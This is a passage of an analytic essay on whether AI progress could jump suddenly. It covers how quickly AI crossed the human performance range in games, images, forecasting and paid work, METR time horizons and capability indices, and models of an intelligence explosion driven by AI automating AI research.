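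Byrnes attributes much of the remaining progress to better training data and to tuning software for particular chips. For example, nanochat, a model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, but it cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from more efficient learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better tuning and 8-fold from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly calls "algorithmic progress" a misleading name, because it includes improvements in data.

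He takes this history as modest support for his answer to Greenblatt. If developers quickly get close to the best efficiency a given method allows, a brain-like method would not need decades of small improvements to become efficient. He also expects such a method to depend much less on training data. But he wrote the essay quickly, has never trained a language model and does not consider the analogy strong evidence.

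The same history is less encouraging for his claim that a gaming card would be enough. Gundlach and colleagues found that innovations helped least at small scale, where more than a decade of work produced less than a 100-fold improvement. A brain-like method might escape this pattern because it would learn differently, but the evidence for such an exception comes from the brain, not from any existing AI system.

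## How AI has moved through the human range so far

Existing AI systems provide evidence on the related question of how quickly machines go from ordinary human performance to the best human performance. If machines can become far more capable than any person, the human range may be only a small part of the whole scale. An AI that improved at a steady rate would then pass through that range quickly, which would look much like a sudden jump.

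### A thin band or a wide one

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both picture a scale of intelligence on which a mouse and a chimpanzee are well below a village idiot, Einstein is only slightly above the village idiot, and the scale continues far beyond Einstein. Most people instead imagine the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends. Yudkowsky and Bostrom reason that because all human brains share nearly the same design, getting from a mouse to a village idiot should take far more engineering than getting from the village idiot to Einstein.

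*How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, explains that the width of the human range determines how much time people have between AI capable enough to affect the economy and AI capable enough to threaten their existence.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is wide. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Bodies with similar designs can also perform very differently. The fastest runners run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners, even though their bodies are nearly identical.

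But AI Impacts also thinks these differences are weak evidence about how hard it is to improve an AI. Every generation of people carries new harmful mutations, which natural selection removes only slowly, so people would vary in ability even if a better brain were extremely hard to design. Similarly, the fact that a machine usually gets worse when a random part breaks doesn't mean that adding a random part would improve it. The time machines have taken to cross the human range is more informative.

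### Games and photographs

AI Impacts collected data on how long AI took to cross the human range on several tasks. Most of the entries are rough, and the range is wider in some than in others.

| Task | Lower end | Upper end | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 42 years |
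| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player in the world, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

Chess has the most detailed record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a 1957 program at about 800 on Elo, the standard rating scale, which is about the level of a human beginner. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, when the human record was Garry Kasparov's 2851. The best program of July 2020 was rated 3558. Programs gained about 43 points a year inside the human range and about 47 a year above it. The early ratings are unreliable, but these figures show no sign that progress sped up or slowed down much at the human level.

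The best-known date for chess is 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match. But one match doesn't prove a higher rating, and AI Impacts estimates that programs passed the best human players in 2006. Go programs were better than beginners by 1987, though few people outside the field were following them. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses 2017 as the year they passed the best humans, because AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that year. In October 2017, a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him.

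AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. In the ImageNet contest, a program has five guesses at what a photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) had five people try the task and took their median error rate, 19%, as the untrained human level. The best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 15.3% in 2012. By 2015 a network had reached 4.5%, slightly better than the 5.1% of a person who had practised on hundreds of pictures. The human range may be narrower here than in chess, because nobody sorts photographs into ImageNet's categories for a living.

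How fast AI seems to have improved at recognizing photographs also depends on the choice of scale. Plotted as the logarithm of the error rate, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly a straight line, with a jump in 2012 when deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) arrived. The blogger srconstantin (2017), in *performance trends in ai*, first concluded from the raw scores that progress was slowing, but gains in raw accuracy have to shrink as it approaches 100%.

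The slow crossings in the table are evidence against the idea that the human range is a thin band. But most of them were in board games, where small groups with little money did much of the early work.

### Paid work and forecasting

More recent crossings have been faster and cover broader tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

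Forecasting shows a similar change. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small that spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reports that AI systems also took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines.

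These professionals are far better than ordinary forecasters, so the comparison covers only the upper part of the human range. AI closed a large gap in that part of the range in about a year. This supports Yudkowsky and Bostrom's view better than the chess record does. It also suggests that how long AI takes to cross a range depends at least as much on how fast the whole field is moving as on how widely people differ.

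Even so, crossing the human range in a year may be a continuation of the earlier trend. To check, we need a measure that covers many years and many models.

### Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of this kind. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR pays skilled programmers and other experts to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

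chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

where *t* is the time a person needs, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

People often misread time horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

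Critics object to the measure itself. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and the sample of human workers is small and biased. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a 50% success rate is a low bar for judging reliability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These are good reasons not to use a horizon to forecast which jobs AI can do. They matter less for detecting a jump, as long as the faults stay the same from one model to the next.

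The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of task. A single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. The index joins many benchmarks together, using models that have taken several of them as links. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the statistical method in a mathematics index that it built to be comparable with the ECI:

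chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Naam cites a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR tested. A linear rise in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

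### A step or a steeper line

A model can land above trend because of a one-time jump or because progress has sped up. After a jump, AI stays a fixed number of months ahead of the old trend. If progress has sped up, no single release stands out much, but the lead grows every month.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of several well-known models. The last column shows how fast the horizon was doubling between each row and the next.

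| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In the table, they appear to grow faster after o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Measured from GPT-4, o1 itself was only about two months ahead of the seven-month trend.

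Epoch AI tested this more carefully in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted later models. On three of four measures, including the ECI and time horizons, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. AI Impacts found that changes of pace in older technologies also usually coincided with discontinuities.

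The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. On it, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests this is because recent training has not focused on such conditions, but it also had only about a year of earlier data on this measure. The other three measures mostly test mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may not apply to AI in general.

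#### How far ahead the releases of 2026 were

Claude Opus 4.6 looked like the clearest jump when it came out. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model then was Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Opus 4.6 arrived two and a half months after it with an estimated 12 hours. We can convert this into months:

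months ahead = doubling time × log₂(new horizon / old horizon) − months between the models

With a doubling time of seven months, Opus 4.6 was about six months ahead of trend. With four months, it was between two and three months ahead. METR's 95% interval for the model runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so on the slower trend it could have been anywhere from two months behind to two years ahead. (These figures start from the previous best model. A line through all the earlier models would give slightly different ones.)

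The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus points out that Mythos was close to trend on the broader ECI.

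In November 2026, METR introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, which can be fast but is not a sudden jump.

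The best evidence for a steeper trend comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). After a year at that pace, Anthropic would be about 11 months ahead of its old trend, with the interval giving a range of 6 to 22 months.

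When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, its progress looks more like a sustained speedup than a single jump. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that three of these models were better than anything the public had seen, and that the whole trend line becomes about twice as steep from around October 2025. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could argue for a jump at Mythos and no change of pace otherwise.

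METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and ruled out faster growth in training computation as an explanation. But the comparison may exaggerate the change. METR cautioned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index measures tasks with easily checked answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

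Google DeepMind gave a different explanation for its own above-trend release, Gemini 4 Argon. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company credited the model's score to more computing power and organisational investment, and said its internal index had otherwise risen at a steady rate. The following month, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

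None of these releases comes close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. By the best estimates, individual models are a few months ahead of trend, and Anthropic's year of faster progress produced a lead of a little under a year. At 1.9 times the old rate, a ten-year lead would take about 11 years to build up, and the faster pace may not last that long. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicts a return to slower growth once reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, takes up a large share of computing budgets.

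An older case, AlphaZero, is still unresolved. Some people consider it a discontinuity in the ability of a single system to play several games, but AI Impacts says it hasn't investigated whether anyone had put much effort into improving that ability before.

### When steady gains look sudden

A pass-or-fail score can jump even when the ability behind it rises evenly. Under Epoch's formula with *a* = 3, a model whose ability rises by one unit a year has a 0.2% chance of answering a question correctly two years before its ability matches the question's difficulty. The chance rises to 5% a year later, 50% the year after, and 95% the year after that. Someone who checked the score every two years could see it go from 0.2% to 50%, or from 5% to 95%.

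The same arithmetic applies to the Remote Labor Index. If ability rises steadily, the odds of success grow by a constant factor each month. The score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, which is about a 27-fold increase in the odds. With steady growth, the score would have been only about 12% halfway through that period, and about three-quarters of the gain would have come in the second half. At that rate, the doubling from 21% to 41.3% in a single release equals less than four months of progress, so it doesn't require a jump in ability. The index has too few published points to show whether growth was steady.

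Researchers argued over this effect in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance while models above a certain size did much better. They called such abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sudden jumps usually came from how the tests were scored. If an addition counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets four of five digits right scores the same as one that gets none right. When they instead measured how much of each answer was wrong, the models improved smoothly with size. In one large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the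 claimed cases of sudden improvement used one of two strict scoring rules.

The reply has held up fairly well, but it is not a complete explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a particular level. This threshold remained even when the scoring gave partial credit. A smooth measure found afterwards also gives no advance warning. And a government worried about AI designing a weapon cares whether the design works, which partial credit does not measure well.

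The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a graded measure that METR has tried for research work. This "expenditure horizon" is the budget below which an AI produces an improvement more cheaply than people would. METR tested six models on a public project to train a small language model as fast as possible, and its estimates ran from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. A pass-or-fail test with a 1% threshold would have shown these small differences as a change from failure to success.

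### The proofs of October and November 2026

Mathematics is the hardest case for the view that AI has progressed steadily, because AI solved several famous problems within about six weeks. On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (October 2026) describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In early November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The Quantum Insider (November 2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the start-up's system found the proof on the third day of a run.

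Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge then proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic later used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. On November 24, OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) calls the two big open problems in optimisation.

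A proof is a very strict pass-or-fail test, since most of a proof usually doesn't count as solving the problem. AI solutions to famous open problems are also likely to cluster because mathematicians have already solved the problems within their reach, leaving only those at least slightly too hard for them. A system whose ability rose steadily would solve none of these problems while it was within the human range and might then solve several soon after leaving it.

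Repeated attempts make the change even sharper. Suppose a model has one chance in a million of proving a conjecture on each attempt, and better models raise that chance tenfold every four months. A developer who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance rises to about 1% after four months, 10% after eight, 63% after twelve and nearly 100% after sixteen. A computer can check each attempt, so failures use up only computing time. Being able to run many copies easily therefore makes the change more sudden, although it doesn't make any single copy better at mathematics.

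If steady progress is the right explanation, lesser results should have come first, and they did. Genewein and colleagues mention faster matrix-multiplication algorithms from 2025, and their list for 2026 includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch. The rise in Anthropic's index also became steeper over the year before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, without a separate jump at the end.

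This evidence is limited because an index can only measure ability up to its hardest questions, and no benchmark grades the difficulty of problems nobody has solved. An index could therefore miss a jump in mathematical ability beyond the level of the best mathematicians. The timing may also reflect when companies decided to devote large amounts of computation to famous conjectures.

Whether the proofs were a discontinuity depends on what we count. The number of famous conjectures proved by AI had been at or near zero, and AI Impacts excludes measures that start at zero because the first item always looks like an infinite leap. It argues that if such a leap matters, some broader and older measure should jump too. A suitable one is the number of famous conjectures settled each year by anyone. If mathematicians had been settling one every two years, the five solved in October and November would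 equal ten years of earlier progress, just enough for a moderate discontinuity. If they had been settling one a year, the five would equal only five years of progress, which is too little to qualify.

There is no agreed list of famous problems, so that calculation is only an illustration. But it shows how steady progress in ability could produce a real discontinuity in results. Mathematicians who followed only their own field had little warning of the proofs. Anyone who followed the capability indices would have known that AI was improving quickly, but not which conjectures it would prove or when.

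### Far above people at some tasks, below them at others

The systems that proved these theorems still do some ordinary intellectual work badly. Newsroom America describes two of METR's newer tests, both of which require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, which is easy for a proof and hard for the choice of a research direction.

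METR calls AI's abilities "jagged". When it compared time horizons across fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different levels. It expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A model could therefore be well past the top of the human range in one kind of work and still be years from reaching it in another.

Naam compares the benchmark results with work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, he finds that AI could complete real tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's data. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because the people METR paid had never seen the code before, while an expert who knows a project may be up to ten times faster. That would leave a factor of three or four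 to be explained by the messiness of real work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

Uneven skills could cause a jump if, as with self-driving cars, AI can replace people only once it has every skill the job needs. AI Impacts replies that the same effect should occur whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common and large discontinuities are rare, so the effect can't usually be very strong.

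The Remote Labor Index provides a more direct test, because a freelance project fails if the agent does any essential part of it badly. Some agents have reached about 21%, and another has reached 41.3%. If all the projects had depended on the same missing skill, scores should have stayed near zero until a model acquired it, then risen almost straight to the top. Different projects evidently require different skills that AI has lacked, and developers have been adding them at different times.

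Poor judgement may limit AI more in research than in freelance work, because research tasks depend more heavily on the kind of judgement that METR tested. A model that can't choose a worthwhile question gains little from being able to answer one quickly. If poor judgement is the main limit on AI's usefulness in research, better judgement would let AI use mathematical and programming abilities that already far exceed most researchers'.

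## Whether AI research by AI would widen the gap quickly

If AI systems design the chips they run on, each improvement they make also makes them faster or more numerous, which brings the next improvement sooner. Human designers don't think faster when chips improve. AI's steady advantage over people could therefore become an accelerating one.

### The speed explosion

An early version of this argument relies on hardware alone. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the idea, calls it the "speed explosion" and traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that two years of design work are enough to double computing speed, and that human-level AI systems take over the work. They achieve the first doubling in two years. They now think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months and the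 next in three. Since

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

their speed would pass every finite level within four years.

Chalmers points out that the laws of physics would stop the process before then. The series also depends on every doubling taking the same amount of design work, and on factories being able to turn a new design into working chips in months, then days, then seconds. Yudkowsky published a version of the argument in 1996 but later marked the article obsolete.

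The statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" for a process in which each machine is better than the last at designing a successor, not just faster. Chalmers notes that an intelligence explosion could happen without a speed explosion, and vice versa. Recent work mostly considers better software, because a developer can use it almost immediately on chips it already has.

### A simple model of the feedback

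Software efficiency is how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is 0.5, for example, total effort has to double twice to double efficiency once.

Once AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers share the work. It therefore takes

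2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long. The table shows the result if the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,023 years |
| 1 | The same | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | 3.3 years |

When *r* is 2, even an endless series of doublings would take only 3.4 years, much as in Solomonoff's argument. Progress becomes very slow when *r* is 0.5, even though AI is still helping to build better AI. So evidence that AI helps in this way isn't enough to show that an explosion is coming.

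### Estimates of *r*

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on *r* in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They use estimates from past progress in three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and the first two include values at which progress would fade.

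Chan and colleagues then calculate how fast fully automated research would accelerate if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed it. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. In their model, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months.

One of their inputs looks high. Their average across the three areas implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6. Economists usually assume that the rate less than doubles, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If the rate were proportional to the number of researchers, as in the simple formula above, and *r* stayed the same, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last and the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months.

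Chan and colleagues list other reasons for doubt. The historical data come from years when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the progress credited to research may have depended on that growth. The estimates also use a crude measure of research effort, the number of people who publish papers. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*.

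### Very fast growth in small steps

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software doubles about nine times in those 17 months, which would take 40 months at the old pace. So when progress reaches ten times its present speed, software is only about two years ahead of the old trend, and no single doubling equals more than four and a half months of past progress. By AI Impacts' measure, this is less than a moderate discontinuity, though it would feel sudden to anyone living through it.

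If the model continued to hold, the lead would exceed ten years in less than two more months. By then software efficiency would have doubled 31 times, making it two billion times as high. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must fall below 1 at some point, because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. How far progress departs from the trend depends mostly on how long the feedback lasts.

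The frequency of improvements also matters. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on the "generation time", which is the time needed for one cycle of improvement, for instance by training a new model. Suppose that ability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If improvements arrive only once per unit, ability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million, which is still extraordinarily fast growth but finite at every date.

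Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Solomonoff's series meets this condition because each design cycle takes half as long as the last. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring such delays arbitrarily close to zero. They can shorten the generation time by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but it is unclear how far that can go.

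Long generations slow the explosion but make each step bigger. If research ran at ten times the present pace and a company released a model every three months, each release would contain two and a half years of progress at the present pace. At 41 times the pace, each would contain about ten years of progress. Research that accelerated smoothly inside a company could therefore reach everyone else as a series of sudden jumps. Ord adds that larger steps would give society less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. Faster research would also widen the gap between competitors, since a six-month lead at ten times the present pace would equal five years of progress at the present pace.

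### Davidson's model and its successors

In 2023, Tom Davidson built a model for Open Philanthropy to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. In his model, most of this period comes before human-level AI, when AI already has a large effect on the economy.

Davidson guessed that crossing the gap would take 10,000 times as much effective compute in training, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible. In a rough first calculation, he estimated that rising investment alone would cross the gap in about eight years. A more detailed version with extra bottlenecks raised the estimate to 12 years. When he also let AI automate part of the research, the estimate fell to about five years. He then ran the model many times with different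 inputs and got a median of about three years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and a tenth over 12 years.

He expected the next stage, from human-level AI to superintelligence, to take less than a year. His main reason was that human-level AI would multiply the effort going into software research by more than ten.

The model can't show whether a discontinuity is likely, because it assumes that ability improves continuously with research effort. Davidson adjusted his estimates to allow for sudden changes the model left out. Some of its inputs are also out of date. He assumed that software efficiency doubled roughly once a year and that effective compute would grow about threefold a year without help from AI. Genewein and colleagues now estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which would cross a 10,000-fold gap in four years without any further acceleration.

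*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) is a later forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027". The group prefers to extrapolate AI's capabilities rather than the revenue of the leading AI companies, because revenue trends change and nobody knows what revenue would mark the arrival of human-level AI. It also considers the revenue projection, in which the companies would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031 if their revenue kept growing about fourfold annually.

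In their 2026 column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues extend the analysis to the wider economy. The main result of a related paper by Chan and colleagues is that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

Two METR researchers and seven other economists built another model in 2026 to examine whether AI could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. METR (2026) describes the model's calibration as a very loose first draft. The most uncertain part is how much more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.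 The researchers find no decisive obstacle in shortages of data, computing power or experiments, and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and software that runs a million extra researchers doesn't supply a million times as many chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic formula to examine the problem. If *K* is the computing power available for research and *L* is the amount of labour, then

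effective effort = (*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

Here *γ* sets the relative importance of computing power, and *σ* measures how easily one input can replace the other.

Suppose labour and computing power both start at 1 and matter equally, and labour then grows a millionfold while computing power stays fixed. If *σ* is 2, effective effort grows about 250,000-fold. If *σ* is 0.5, it at most doubles, however many researchers are added. Whitfill and Wu show that with *σ* below 1, software alone can cause an explosion only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed team of people could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

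They estimated *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so the amount of computing each company used per employee helps show how well computing and employees can replace each other. Their basic calculation gave a *σ* of 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and such experiments take more computing power as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated *σ* at −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress. More efficient algorithms don't help in this version, because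 they reduce the computing power needed for the final model and for the experiments in the same proportion.

The data don't show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That comes close to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

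The dispute is about how much a clever researcher can learn from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full scale reliably predict full-scale results, researchers can run a thousand times as many useful tests on the same chips. But a fixed reduction in test size brings only a one-time gain, so AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments to sustain an intelligence explosion. Small experiments can also understate an idea's value, as with the Transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM design was modest at small scale and became much larger with more computation.

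*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI can make more research progress with the same amount of experimental computing. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models eight open-ended research problems. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, and the same separate coding agent did the programming for every model. They compared each model with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' score with 2.3 times less experimental computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

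This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Yet the models' final scores are not growing any faster and still double every 14.6 months. Both can be true if scores level off as a project goes on, because people then need far more computing to match a slightly better score. So AI is quickly becoming more efficient with experiments, but the quality of its finished work is not yet improving any faster. Each project was also limited to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip, so it is unclear whether the same skill would save much computing at the scale of a leading model.

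### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticizes the claim that rapid growth would last. He defines the singularity hypothesis as a period of accelerating growth that leaves AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence, and that past growth isn't enough. For example, a famous 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to an infinite number of people by 2026.

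Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Chalmers, who argued that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design. As an example, Chalmers compared the computer pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad answers that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his success doesn't show that the returns would stay high over many generations of machines.

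#### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because they would be looking for the same remaining discoveries.

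The *r* model already includes this effect. The question is whether the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and Thorstad's own example of Moore's law suggests it can. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, while effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That implies an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold. But the effort included money for equipment as well as labour, so the figure for labour alone would be lower, and returns in chip-making may be weak evidence about returns in software.

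#### Bottlenecks and physical limits

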